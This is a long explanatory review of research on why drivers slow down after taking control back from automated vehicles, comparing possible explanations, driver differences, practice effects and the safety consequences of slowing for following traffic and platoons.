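The steering wheel also produced the highest peak deceleration when drivers left the motorway, at 1.41 m/s² compared with 0.95 m/s² for the pedals. But this figure combines braking with sideways movement, and Karimi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the sideways movement. Anyone relying on the combined figure alone could easily mistake abrupt steering for cautious braking.

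None of these drivers did a manual drive for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether any of them were slower than usual. It does show that the control used to take over can change speed by as much as mild caution might. If caution is the cause, drivers who take over with a button should still be slower than in manual driving once they have had time to reach the pedals. If drivers are slower only when they take over with the brake, the slowing is probably part of the takeover itself.

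### Losing speed before pressing the accelerator

A car may slow down before its driver makes any decision about speed, sometimes even before the takeover. Alms and Wagner (2026) describe a traffic simulation in which an automated car can slow down after issuing a takeover request to leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. Although this is a model rather than an observation of real drivers, a car programmed this way would hand over control at a lower speed and with a longer headway. A researcher who measured only the driving after the takeover might attribute both to the driver.

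After the takeover, the car keeps losing speed until the driver presses the accelerator. The Delft simulator results support this explanation well, and it may also account for the brief loss of speed on the Gothenburg test track.

If this is all that happens, the slowing should stop within moments of the driver first pressing the accelerator, and drivers who press it sooner should lose less speed. Researchers could test this by programming a simulated car to hold its speed until the driver touches a pedal. Any remaining slowing would have to come from the driver.

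Accelerator records don't show why a driver's foot is off the pedal. A driver feeling around for the pedal would produce the same trace as one deliberately letting the car slow down while checking the mirrors. A camera in the footwell would help distinguish them, because a driver whose foot rests on the accelerator without pressing it, or hovers over the brake, is more likely to be slowing by choice than one whose foot is still moving from the floor.

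### Relearning how the car feels

Drivers learn how much to turn the wheel or press a pedal to get the response they want, but what they learned may no longer be right by the time they take over. Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested this in a real car at Stanford University in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016). According to R&D World's *Taking Back Control of an Autonomous Car Affects Human Steering Behavior* (2016), 22 people drove a 15-second track course with one lane change, and the car drove them back to the start after each run.

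After four normal runs, the researchers made the steering far more sensitive for the next ten, much as it feels at higher speed. Drivers now had to turn the steering wheel only two degrees, instead of the usual 15, to turn the front wheels by one degree. The researchers told drivers about the change and let them try it on the straight, but the drivers still steered noticeably differently. When the normal setting returned for the last six runs, they turned the steering wheel too little.

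Russell and colleagues found that drivers needed time to get used to a change in steering ratio, but not to a change in how heavy the wheel felt. The drivers took one to two minutes to return to their earlier steering, according to Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) in *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*.

Mole and colleagues tested whether people can adjust to speed just by watching the road. They had 20 drivers take over on simulated bends after 10 to 12 seconds of automated steering. The car always moved at 30 mph (48 km/h), but the researchers could make the ground appear to pass 50% faster or slower. Doing this while people were steering made them turn too much or too little, but doing it only during automation had no clear effect on how they steered afterwards. The drivers probably hadn't adjusted to the speed they saw while the car was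 steering itself. If so, someone who hands over control in slow traffic and takes it back at motorway speed may not be ready for how the car responds, even if they have been watching the road.

Both experiments measured steering, so applying their results to the pedals goes beyond what they tested. A car needs more power to hold 130 km/h than 50 km/h, mainly because of air resistance. If drivers press the accelerator about as far as they did when they last drove, those who last drove at 50 km/h will slow down when they take over at 130 km/h, and those who last drove at 130 km/h will speed up when they take over at 50 km/h. Relearning would therefore make speed more variable, with errors in both directions, rather than consistently lower.

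Researchers could test this by making the accelerator more sensitive for some takeovers and less sensitive for others. Drivers who were relearning the pedal would at first go too fast when it was more sensitive and too slow when it was less sensitive. Cautious drivers should slow down in both cases, although a car that feels strange might also make people more careful.

Madigan and colleagues suspected that drivers in their overtaking experiment were relearning the pedals, but their speed stayed just as variable across twelve overtakes. The Stanford drivers adapted over repeated short runs, even though the car drove itself between runs, so drivers who were relearning the pedals would probably have improved too.

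### Expecting trouble in a simulator

People in takeover experiments know that researchers are watching how they respond, and many have just seen something go wrong on a previous drive. They may slow down after a takeover request because they expect an obstacle, as some drivers may have done in Peng and colleagues' experiment. This caution would come from the experimental setting, so it might not carry over to a commute on which nearly every takeover is uneventful.

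The evidence that simulators change how people take over is about response times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road experiment in which drivers responded faster than in a simulator. Neither comparison shows whether drivers also slowed down more or less in real cars than in simulators.

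A simulator could even make people less cautious. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so by Wilde's theory drivers should feel less at risk and slow down less than they would on a real road. Fear of a staged obstacle would have the opposite effect, and no study has measured which of the two affects speed more.

A manual drive with the same hazards would help identify the effect of expecting trouble. If people are slow because they expect a crashed car round the next bend, they should be slow in the manual drive too. They should also relax after several uneventful takeovers and become more careful after a hazard. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues limited this expectation by saving the crashed vehicles for each person's last drive, although the drivers still knew they were in an experiment.

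### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in how long the slowing should last and how drivers' gaze should change. The table covers non-critical takeovers and compares driving after them with the same person's manual driving.

| Explanation | Timing | Gaze | Headway | Repetition | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Lasts until the driver has caught up with the traffic | Slower drivers are still searching | Longer | Fades as confidence grows | Depends on how demanding the road feels |
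| Return to preferred speed | Ends at the driver's usual speed | No link | Returns to usual | No change | Follows the gap between the automation's speed and the driver's |
| Takeover control | First few seconds | No lasting link | Little lasting change | Fades only if drivers get quicker with the control | No fixed pattern |
| Late accelerator press | Ends soon after the first press | May be on the controls at first | Briefly longer | Fades if drivers find the pedal sooner | More km/h lost on faster roads |
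| Relearning vehicle feel | Perhaps one to two minutes of driving | No link | More variable | Fades, but returns if the feel changes | Larger when speed has changed since the driver last had control |
| Expecting trouble | Also present in manual drives with hazards | Looking for hazards | Longer in both kinds of drive | Fades without hazards and returns after one | Follows the hazards people expect |

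Checking whether the slowing fades with practice is a weak test on its own, because nearly every explanation allows it to. Comparing roads with different speed limits is not much better. A tired driver might be more cautious on a busy 50 km/h street than on an empty motorway, while a coasting car loses more speed on the motorway.

Several explanations can also apply to the same takeover. A driver might lose 5 km/h before finding the accelerator, then notice a lorry close by and decide not to speed up until it has moved away. The late accelerator press would explain the slower driving in the first few seconds, and caution would explain the rest.

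### What researchers have measured

Caution involves both a feeling or judgement about risk and a resulting change in driving. Researchers have measured each after takeovers, but rarely in the same drivers, and the experiments covered here don't link them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues recorded what the assessors were thinking, but the assessors didn't control the car's speed. In their matched-speed study, Delmas and colleagues examined both perceived safety and braking, but they used perceived safety to explain comfort and analysed braking separately. They also compared two automated speeds with each other and had no manual baseline for the takeovers.

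Gruden and colleagues came closer to testing this by recording signs of stress, which took longer to return to normal than speed did. If stress was keeping drivers slow, they should have stayed slow for as long as it lasted. The finding is only weak evidence against caution, because the body takes time to calm down and drivers may have stopped worrying well before the readings returned to normal.

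Gaze would be better evidence, because cautious drivers are supposed to slow down to give themselves time to look around. Karimi, Hazoor and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Chen and others in which drivers who took over to leave a motorway had more unsettled gaze and braked harder. Cautious drivers would be expected to do both, but a driver who saw the exit late would also look around quickly and then brake hard. To distinguish caution from seeing the exit late, researchers would need to know whether the same driver goes slower in takeovers where they search for longer, and speeds up after checking the mirrors and the road ahead.

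The researchers could test Wilde's theory by asking drivers how risky the takeover felt, and Fuller's by asking how difficult it was. They should ask the same questions at the same place in a manual drive, because some people rate everything as risky. Drivers should answer soon after the takeover, but not while they are still settling into it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that thinking aloud may have made their assessors more analytical than usual, and a question about danger could likewise make drivers more careful.

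Headway is useful as evidence of caution only if researchers measure it once the driver has settled behind another car, because slowing down for any reason lengthens it. A longer steady headway than in manual driving would suggest caution. Louw and colleagues found shorter headways, though only after automated car-following on a simulated urban road.

The best-supported explanation for a dip in speed that lasts a few seconds is that drivers press the accelerator late. Caution would more naturally explain driving that stays slow for minutes, but researchers have not yet established that this happens after ordinary takeovers. Calling the slowing "caution" is therefore mostly an interpretation for now.

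A more direct test would vary how much drivers can see before they take over. All of them would put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator 30 seconds beforehand, while the automation drove at their own usual speed. Half would see the road during those 30 seconds, and the other half would see it only when they took control. If drivers slow down to give themselves time to take in the traffic, the second group should slow down more. The experiment by Pampel and colleagues couldn't show this, because its 50 seconds' notice gave people time both to look around and to get ready to accelerate.

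## Which drivers slow down most, and does it fade with practice?

People who keep long gaps to the car ahead in manual driving tend to reach lower speeds after a takeover, and older drivers braked more than younger ones in at least one experiment. But the researchers mostly compared drivers with one another, not with their own manual driving, so the drivers who were slowest after a takeover may not be the ones who slowed down most. There is less evidence on practice, but over a few takeovers, drivers seem to control their speed more smoothly without clearly going faster or slower.

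### People who leave long gaps

de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), in *Once a driver, always a driver*, tested whether manual driving style predicts what people do after a takeover. They put 38 Porsche employees, all aged 40 or under, in a moving simulator. The participants first drove manually, following one car on a motorway at 130 km/h and another on a rural road at 100 km/h, and then driving alone on a course with bends and narrow stretches. Most came back on a later day for an automated motorway drive at 130 km/h, during which they watched a comedy series. Six times, the car issued a takeover request because roadworks blocked the lane ahead, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds' notice.

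Drivers who had left longer gaps in manual driving reached lower minimum speeds after the takeovers. The rank correlation was −0.31 for gaps on the motorway and −0.45 for gaps on the rural road. With about 36 drivers, the first is just short of significance at the 5% level and the second is clearly significant. Even the stronger correlation explains only about a fifth of the variation in drivers' rankings.

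The link was about equally strong at every time budget, so it doesn't only reflect how people react when rushed. It grew slightly stronger when de Winter and colleagues controlled for driving experience, which makes it unlikely that the link arose because novices both hang back and brake a lot.

These takeovers were critical. Minimum speed is an imperfect measure of who slows down most, because people who usually drive slower will tend to reach lower speeds even if a takeover affects everyone equally. This may have happened in the simulator, where the people who left long gaps also drove slower on the manual course.

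The correlations may therefore mean that people who drive carefully in manual driving also do so in takeovers. de Winter and colleagues point out that if manual driving very strongly predicted how people drive in takeovers, much takeover research would duplicate research on ordinary driving. Their correlations for speed are too modest to suggest such duplication. The strongest correlation they found between manual driving and takeovers was 0.66, for how long people took to change lanes.

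### Aggressive drivers with little time

A smaller experiment had similar results, but only under pressure. *Investigating the Impact of Driving Style on the Take-Over Performance* (2020) classified 20 people as normal (12) or aggressive (8) drivers, based on how hard they braked and accelerated while manually driving behind another car. The participants then took over control of a simulated Level 3 car with five or seven seconds' notice, sometimes after a visual task.

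Normal drivers braked significantly harder than aggressive ones only when drivers had five seconds to take over and had been doing the visual task. Driving style had no significant effect on takeover time, minimum time to collision or sideways acceleration. The researchers suggest that aggressive drivers had more practice with emergencies and so made steadier evasive manoeuvres.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the drivers' past emergencies. Aggressive drivers might also have braked less because they were comfortable passing closer to a hazard. One group had only eight people, and the experiment had several conditions and measures, so a single significant difference could easily be due to chance. The result weakly supports the Porsche study, but it is weaker evidence that aggressive drivers handle takeovers better.

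### Older drivers

The clearest evidence that older drivers brake more comes from an experiment by Körber and others. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluation of the effects of age-friendly human-machine interfaces* that its 36 older drivers braked more often and harder than its 36 younger ones, and kept a longer time to collision. Age had no significant effect on takeover time, so the older drivers can't have braked harder simply because they started late. This makes deliberate caution more plausible. However, older drivers may also brake more in manual driving, which comparing age groups after a takeover doesn't reveal.

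Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) gave drivers far more time in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, a simulator study in Newcastle. They tested 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. The drivers either watched the road or read aloud from a tablet during one minute of automated driving. The car then gave them 20 seconds' notice of a stationary vehicle in its lane.

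Reading before a takeover delayed older drivers much more than younger ones, though nobody in either group crashed. After reading, older drivers took an average of 4.47 seconds to take over, compared with 3.10 seconds for younger drivers. When both groups had been watching the road, the older drivers were slightly quicker, at 2.35 seconds compared with 2.60.

Older drivers also had a higher peak resulting acceleration than younger drivers, 2.95 m/s² compared with 2.26 m/s² (p = 0.023). Their later start after reading can't explain much of the difference. On the motorway, at 60 mph (97 km/h), a driver who braked steadily from the takeover until just before the obstacle would need about 0.86 m/s² if they took over after 4.47 seconds and 0.79 m/s² if they took over after 3.10 seconds. The lane beside them was also empty, so drivers didn't have to brake at all.

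The older drivers also turned the wheel more, so their higher resulting acceleration may come mostly from steering. Li and colleagues did not analyse speed or braking separately, so the Newcastle results don't show that older drivers slowed down more.

Half the conditions in the same experiment used a city road at 30 mph (48 km/h), with the same 20 seconds' notice. Peak resulting acceleration did not differ significantly between the two roads, unlike in the hazard scenarios tested by Du and colleagues, where drivers had less time to respond on the highway.

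Li and colleagues review other age comparisons, with mixed results. Miller and others found no significant effect of age on takeover performance, and Molnar found that drivers aged 65 to 75 behaved much like those aged 25 to 45. Clark and Feng found older drivers more cautious and stable. Li and colleagues think the 20 seconds' notice in their own study may have made age differences in takeover time easier to see, because it made the takeover less demanding. They cite research in which older people were slower than younger people at simple reaction tasks, but equally fast and less accurate at complex ones.

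### Three profiles after a takeover request

Researchers can also group drivers by what they do after the takeover instead of by age or manual driving style. Sekadakis, Trösterer and colleagues did this with simulated Level 2 and Level 3 drives in *Identifying driving profiles after take over request in automated vehicles*. Sekadakis describes the three-step method in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*.

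The first is principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measures with a few new ones. Someone who brakes hard will usually have a high maximum deceleration, a high average deceleration and a variable speed, so counting all three separately would give braking too much weight. The analysis first puts each measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then forms weighted sums:

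component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Each z is a rescaled measure and each w is its weight. The weights are set so that the first component captures as much of the variation as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. An invented example has two measures, deceleration and speed variability, each weighted 0.71. A driver who is average on both measures scores 0 on the component, and a driver 2 standard deviations above average in deceleration and 1.5 above in speed variability scores about 2.5.

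The next step, k-means clustering, sorts the scores into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres among the data. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the combinations of measures that best separate the groups.

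This produced three profiles:

| Profile | Takeover time | Driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passive and slow | Long | Mild accelerations, little variation in speed |
| Nervous and moderate | Intermediate | Abrupt changes in deceleration, highly variable speed |
| Normal and quick | Short | Smoother adjustments, moderate variation in speed |

"Slow" here refers to response time. The slow drivers changed speed gently, and their profile includes no sign that they drove slower than usual. The nervous drivers braked hardest. They were less common than the others, but Sekadakis, Trösterer and colleagues consider them a significant safety concern because of that braking.

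The interface may partly explain why some drivers were in the slow group. Some drives used a display called HADRIAN, which counted down to the handover. With it, drivers noticed the request sooner but took longer to take over, apparently because they used the time to prepare. A driver who waits for the countdown can therefore look passive while following the car's guidance.

It's also unclear how distinct the groups are. K-means will sort drivers into three groups if the researcher sets that number, even if drivers vary smoothly from gentle to harsh. *Automated vehicles*, another clustering study of Level 3 takeovers, found two main profiles. It also linked smoother steering and pedal use to positive experiences of the takeover, and rougher control to negative feelings, which at least fits the label "nervous".

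### One driver, several kinds of takeover

A profile describes a type of driver only if the same person consistently falls into the same group, and recordings from real roads suggest that many people would not. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, analysed 739 takeovers by 16 men driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise or Teslas with Autopilot, both Level 2 systems. They grouped the takeovers by speed, acceleration and steering in the first ten seconds of manual driving.

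About 63% of the takeovers involved little change in speed or direction, and all 16 drivers had some of these. Another 23% involved strong braking, and these came from 15 of the 16 drivers.

Braking and ordinary takeovers differed mostly in the road ahead. When Super Cruise drivers were about to leave the highway, they reached the exit an average of 14.5 seconds after a braking takeover and 30.1 seconds after an ordinary one. When no exit was coming, their lowest speed later in the next minute averaged 29 km/h after braking takeovers and 71 km/h after ordinary ones. These drivers probably braked because they could see slow traffic or a turn. Drivers may still differ from one another in the same situation, but researchers who pool all takeovers could conclude that a driver is cautious when their daily route just requires more braking.

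### The second and third takeover

Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, studied repeated takeovers by 104 participants, who drove a simulated car while wearing a virtual-reality headset. For takeovers that drivers started voluntarily, the researchers averaged several measures over the first four seconds of manual driving.

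| Takeover | Number | Mean speed | Mean acceleration | Acceleration fluctuation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 109 | 85.2 km/h | −0.50 m/s² | 0.84 |
| Second | 37 | 84.5 km/h | −0.75 m/s² | 0.68 |
| Third or later | 14 | 85.4 km/h | −0.65 m/s² | 0.59 |

The speeds are poor evidence for Ansar and Farooq's suggestion that drivers became more cautious after their first experience and then more confident. Average speed fell by 0.7 km/h from the first takeover to the second, while individual speeds had a standard deviation of about 10 km/h. If the takeovers were independent, the standard error of that drop would be about 1.9 km/h. The later rise is just as uncertain because it is based on 14 takeovers.

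Mean acceleration is more informative about slowing. At −0.50 m/s², a car loses about 7 km/h in four seconds, and at −0.65 m/s² about 9 km/h. So drivers lost speed after voluntary takeovers, and the loss did not shrink with repetition. Ansar and Farooq compared takeovers with one another and not with manual driving, so some of that loss could be normal for the road or could have happened while drivers were finding the accelerator.

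Drivers seem to have become smoother over repeated takeovers. The fluctuation index, which is lower when acceleration is steadier, fell by 30% between the first takeover and the third or later ones. Relative to the scatter, this change was larger than any change in speed. However, only some participants took over more than once, and those who did may have been smoother drivers to begin with. The spread of speed within each four-second period barely changed, which is closer to the lasting variability Madigan and colleagues found in their overtaking experiment.

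### From one session to months of use

A single session may overestimate how much drivers slow down, because almost everything is new to them. They have to learn how to switch the automation off and how the simulated car responds, and they may expect each takeover request to mean trouble. Practice should reduce these problems. Ansar and Farooq found that people who had switched between automated and manual control before were less likely to respond late to takeover requests.

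Drivers in an experiment often practise only one kind of takeover. In the Porsche study, all six requests led to roadworks that drivers had to pass by changing lanes. After two or three requests, drivers could know before looking up that they would need to change lanes. Someone who uses automation every day meets a wider mix of situations, and perhaps only rarely an urgent one.

A single session could also understate how much drivers slow down. Participants who know researchers are watching may stay alert, and one minute of reading, as in the Newcastle study, gives them little time to lose track of the road. After months without trouble, a driver might trust the car enough to become absorbed in something else, and then need longer to catch up after a takeover. But a driver who trusts the car may instead see no reason to slow down.

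Averaging over a session can also hide the effect of practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver slows by 6 km/h after the first takeover and that this slowdown halves with each later one. The average over six takeovers is about 2 km/h, which is a third of the first slowdown and roughly ten times the sixth, so it describes neither a beginner nor a practised user. Many researchers randomise the order of the conditions, which makes comparisons between conditions fairer but doesn't remove this problem.

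Yang and colleagues studied drivers who were closer to experienced users. They recorded an average of about 25 hours of driving from each Cadillac driver and 60 from each Tesla driver. Most of the drivers' takeovers involved little change in speed, as one would expect if any early slowing had worn off. But the study did not compare early trips with later ones, so these drivers may never have slowed down much.

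Recordings of everyday driving, such as those Wang and Zhou published in 2026, could help answer this if researchers followed each driver from the first week with a new system. They would need to compare early and late takeovers made for the same reason, at similar speeds and in similar traffic. Experienced users may learn to take over sooner, before they need to brake. Their average braking would then fall even if they responded to any given gap as they did in the first week.

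## Does slowing down make takeovers safer?

Driving slower after a takeover gives the driver more time to respond to hazards ahead and makes any crash less severe. But it also shrinks the gap to the vehicle behind, and it is poor evidence that the driver has understood the road situation. No published study seems to show that drivers who slow down after a takeover crash less often than those who don't. The evidence that drivers are safer when they are told earlier to take over is stronger.

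### What a lower speed gains

Suppose two drivers approach the same stationary car from the same distance, one at 90 km/h and the other at 100 km/h. Each takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the slower driver stops just short of the car, the faster one hits it at about 52 km/h. The initial 10 km/h difference grows because a car that brakes steadily loses half its speed in the last quarter of its braking distance.

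The link between speed and crashes is among the best established in road safety. The usual summary is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)^k

The exponent k is about 2 for injury crashes and about 4 for fatal crashes, although later estimates are lower for urban streets. If mean speed on a road falls from 100 to 90 km/h, the model predicts 19% fewer injury crashes and 34% fewer fatal crashes.

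These figures are hard to apply to the few seconds after a takeover. The power model describes what happens over months or years when traffic as a whole changes speed, while a takeover involves one driver slowing down briefly. Suppose a driver takes over twice in an hour and each time drives at 90 km/h instead of 100 km/h for ten seconds. Even if the full 34% reduction applied during those 20 seconds, the risk of a fatal crash over the hour would fall by only about 0.2%.

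That calculation treats the seconds after a takeover as no more dangerous than any others, which may be wrong. If they were ten times as dangerous, the same slowdown would reduce the risk over the hour by nearly 2%. Nobody seems to have measured how the danger in those seconds compares with the rest of the drive. The benefit also depends on timing, since a driver who is back at 100 km/h when a lorry pulls out gains nothing from having been slower ten seconds earlier.

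### The vehicle behind

A driver who slows down gains room in front but loses it behind. Suppose a driver brakes after a takeover and loses 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), slightly more than the median loss in the Delft simulator. The driver behind brakes in exactly the same way, but starts 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by

gap lost = speed lost × follower's delay = 6 × 1.5 = 9 metres

At 100 km/h, a one-second gap is about 28 metres, so the follower loses a third of it.

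The gap between the cars shrinks by 9 metres whether the driver in front brakes gently or hard, but it shrinks more slowly with gentle braking. The table compares gentle and hard braking for two cars that start one second apart at 100 km/h.

| First driver's braking | Time taken to lose 6 m/s | Highest closing speed | Follower's shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 6 s | 1.5 m/s | 13.3 s |
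| 2 m/s² | 3 s | 3 m/s | 7.0 s |
| 6 m/s² | 1 s | 6 m/s | 3.6 s |

Gentle slowing is therefore much easier for the following driver to handle, provided they notice it. A driver who only lifts off the accelerator may slow down without the brake lights coming on, so the following driver has to notice the gap shrinking. If noticing takes three seconds, the gap shrinks by 18 metres in that time.

Drivers following in a queue can lose more speed than the car ahead. If each driver loses 10% more than the one in front, a loss of 6 m/s grows to nearly 10 m/s by the fifth follower. Traffic engineers call this growth string instability. In one of the two published drives from the Queensland experiment, the driver ahead took over late and reacted sharply, and the automated vehicle behind had to stop.

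The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes string instability into account while a Level 3 car is driving itself. If another vehicle cuts in or brakes, the car must restore its following distance without harsh braking, except in an emergency. This requirement does not apply to a person who takes over from the automation.

Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends on where the danger is. Braking makes sense for a driver approaching a queue with nobody behind, but it mostly adds risk when the road ahead is open and a lorry is 20 metres behind.

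### Takeovers in simulated traffic

Testing these effects with real drivers on a busy motorway would be dangerous, so researchers use traffic simulations. Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2024), in *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions*, reviewed recent simulations of traffic that mixes automated and ordinary vehicles. In most of them, traffic became safer as the share of automated vehicles grew, but none was specifically about takeovers.

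Papadimitriou and colleagues simulated takeovers in platoons, groups of vehicles that follow one another closely under automated speed control. In the most advanced platoons, the vehicles exchange data by radio and can keep gaps of only 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. A meta-analysis the researchers cite found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If the vehicle in front stopped dead just as the driver behind had to take over, that driver could not respond in time.

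Slowing down is also riskier in a platoon. A gap of 0.6 seconds is less than 17 metres at 100 km/h, so losing 9 metres would remove more than half of it. Automated followers can respond in much less than 1.5 seconds, which reduces the loss. The risk is greatest when the follower's driver has also just had to take over.

Takeovers in the simulation went worse when the two vehicles differed more in speed and when the rear vehicle started out faster. This supports slowing down when the driver taking over is in the rear vehicle. If that driver is in the front vehicle, slowing down can create the speed difference that makes takeovers go worse.

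Papadimitriou and colleagues also changed how to judge whether a takeover succeeds. Researchers usually count a takeover as safe if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget, but this leaves out the time the driver then needs to brake. The new method includes braking time by comparing when the driver no longer needs to brake to avoid a collision with the last moment they can still avoid one.

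A driver can take over within the time budget and still crash. In an invented example, a car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 50 metres ahead when the takeover request comes, and the time budget is four seconds. The driver takes over after 3.5 seconds, with 15 metres left, and brakes gently at 2 m/s². At that rate, the driver needs 25 metres to stop gaining on the vehicle ahead and would not do so until 8.5 seconds after the request, but the collision comes at about 5.3 seconds.

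In the platoon simulation, the new method identified critical conflicts and virtual crashes that the usual comparison missed. Traffic models generally prevent vehicles from colliding, so the researchers calculated the crashes afterwards by processing the results to allow for imperfect drivers. The simulation is therefore useful for finding conditions that make takeovers riskier, but it can't be used to estimate how often such takeovers would lead to crashes on a real road.

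Sekadakis simulated a 50 km section of the motorway between Athens and Thessaloniki. The simulated drivers took over from Level 2 and Level 3 automation, and their behaviour was based on the three driving profiles from the simulator experiment. Sekadakis varied the time budget and the share of automated vehicles, and used time to collision to map where conflicts arose.

Takeovers shortened the time to collision whatever the time budget. The shortest times occurred mainly near lane closures and places where the automation had to stop driving, and merging traffic shortened them further. A larger share of automated vehicles raised the average time to collision along the road, but it stayed short in these places.

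An average can therefore improve while the places where drivers take over stay dangerous. If many cars reach the limit of their automation at the same roadworks, their drivers may all slow down within a few hundred metres of one another. Most takeover experiments can't reveal this problem because only one person takes over at a time.

Sekadakis's summary of the thesis doesn't give the size of the drop in time to collision, and a small drop from a long time may be harmless. As with recordings of everyday driving, part of the drop may occur because drivers take over when a gap is already closing. Still, extra notice didn't remove the effect, which suggests that longer time budgets aren't a complete solution.

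### Slow, but not yet watching the road

A driver can slow down after a takeover without knowing what the surrounding traffic is doing. Two drivers might both slow from 100 to 90 km/h, one while checking the mirrors and the other while searching the dashboard to see whether the automation is off. Their speed records would look the same, but only the first driver would know about a motorcycle in the next lane.

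In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) studied where people look in real cars, using four experiments on a test track and public roads. A hidden driver or similar arrangement stood in for the automation. For up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. At 100 km/h, a car travels over 400 metres in that time.

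Drivers sometimes have good reason to look away from the road ahead during a takeover. A driver who has been reading ought to check the mirrors, and one who has forgotten how to switch off the automation must look at the controls. But Pipkorn found that several drivers looked mainly off the road both before and just after the request. Drivers also looked at the instruments, took hold of the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals in varying orders, so a driver whose hands or feet were in place had not necessarily looked at the road.

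Fifteen seconds is longer than the eight to ten seconds drivers took to settle at a steady speed on the city road studied by Gruden and colleagues. This suggests that a steady speed is a poor sign that attention is back to normal, but the roads and drivers were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that speed recovers before attention.

Despite reduced attention, every driver in Pipkorn's automated-driving experiments responded to the takeover request, and those who then met a hazard responded to that too. When the request came before the hazard, people generally drove and responded much as they did in a manual baseline. Pipkorn concludes that simulator studies had overstated the severity of automation's effects, partly because simulators lack realistic motion and real danger.

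A notable number of drivers crashed into an object they had not been warned about after a period of very reliable assisted driving, in which they were supposed to supervise the car. When an automated system issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. The request seems to have protected these drivers, whether or not they slowed down. On the Gothenburg test track, people reached a slightly higher maximum speed after automation than in manual driving, and still dealt with the cones.

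A small experiment with no crashes is only weak evidence that takeovers are safe. If 30 people take over and none crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also used only hazards they could stage safely. A driver who copes with an object straight ahead might still change lanes without noticing a car coming up quickly from behind.

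### The driver as a safety fallback

A driver serving as the fallback for Level 3 automation has to respond to a takeover request and, soon afterwards, know enough about the road to drive safely. Slowing down may give the driver more time to understand the road, but it doesn't show that they have.

The checks in Regulation 157 show how difficult it is to measure a driver's readiness. While the car is driving itself, it must detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head or body. Someone absorbed in a film could easily pass. That is reasonable because the driver is allowed to watch one, but passing is weak evidence that they are ready to drive.

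The check is stricter once the car has issued a takeover request. The system can then switch off once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and it has confirmed that they are attentive. It counts them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. A camera can confirm that a driver is facing the road, but not that they have noticed a hazard such as a stopped van.

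A driver can also switch off the automated system by holding the wheel and braking harder than the system is, and the provisions on braking require no separate check of where the driver is looking. An inattentive driver can therefore take control by braking, so taking over this way does not confirm that the driver is following the traffic. There is a good reason to allow it, since a driver who sees a danger the system has not detected must be able to brake at once.

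Taking control removes another safeguard. If nobody responds to the request, the car slows down and stops by itself, which is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. A driver who responds promptly without understanding the road prevents that manoeuvre. Emergency braking and similar systems remain available, but they act only when a collision is close. In some situations, a driver who responds before they are ready could be worse off than one who doesn't respond.

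### When a takeover looks successful too early

A smooth, slow takeover scores well on most of the usual measures because the driver brakes gently, steers steadily and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. On an empty road, even a driver who has barely looked up may score well, because nothing happens that would test what they have noticed. Researchers who stop measuring after ten seconds will also miss later mistakes, such as one the driver makes when a lorry merges at twelve seconds.

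*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Kexin Liang and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology, found 38 measures of how well takeovers go and no generally accepted standard. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may reduce their trust in the automation.

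Minimum time to collision usually covers only the vehicle ahead, so it also misses what happens behind. A driver who brakes hard on a clear motorway may appear perfectly safe by this measure while forcing the driver behind to brake hard too. Recording the distance to the following vehicle and its closing speed would correct this and is easy in a simulator, but experiments on speed after a takeover have rarely included a following vehicle.

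Scoring takeovers too early could become a safety problem if cars learn from the scores. In *Learning From Drivers*, Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that finds the most similar past takeovers and reuses the time budget from the one with the best performance. Good performance means quick responses, gentle braking, steady steering and a long minimum time to collision. It doesn't include where the driver looked or what they had noticed.

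Suppose the system gives a driver five seconds, and they take over calmly on an empty road without checking the mirrors. All the scores are good, so the system stores five seconds as a successful time budget and may use it again for a similar driver, who may have a car alongside and need to check the mirrors. Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating the system. Adding measures of gaze could reduce this problem, and they already suggest measures of attention as a future extension.

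A better takeover test would include a task that drivers could handle only if they had looked around. In a simulator, researchers could have a car approach in the next lane shortly after the takeover and ask the driver to change lanes when it is safe. They could vary the delay after the takeover, using 5, 10 and 20 seconds for example, and repeat the test during manual driving as a baseline. If slower drivers made fewer unsafe lane changes, that would be much better evidence than a smooth speed trace that slowing down helps.

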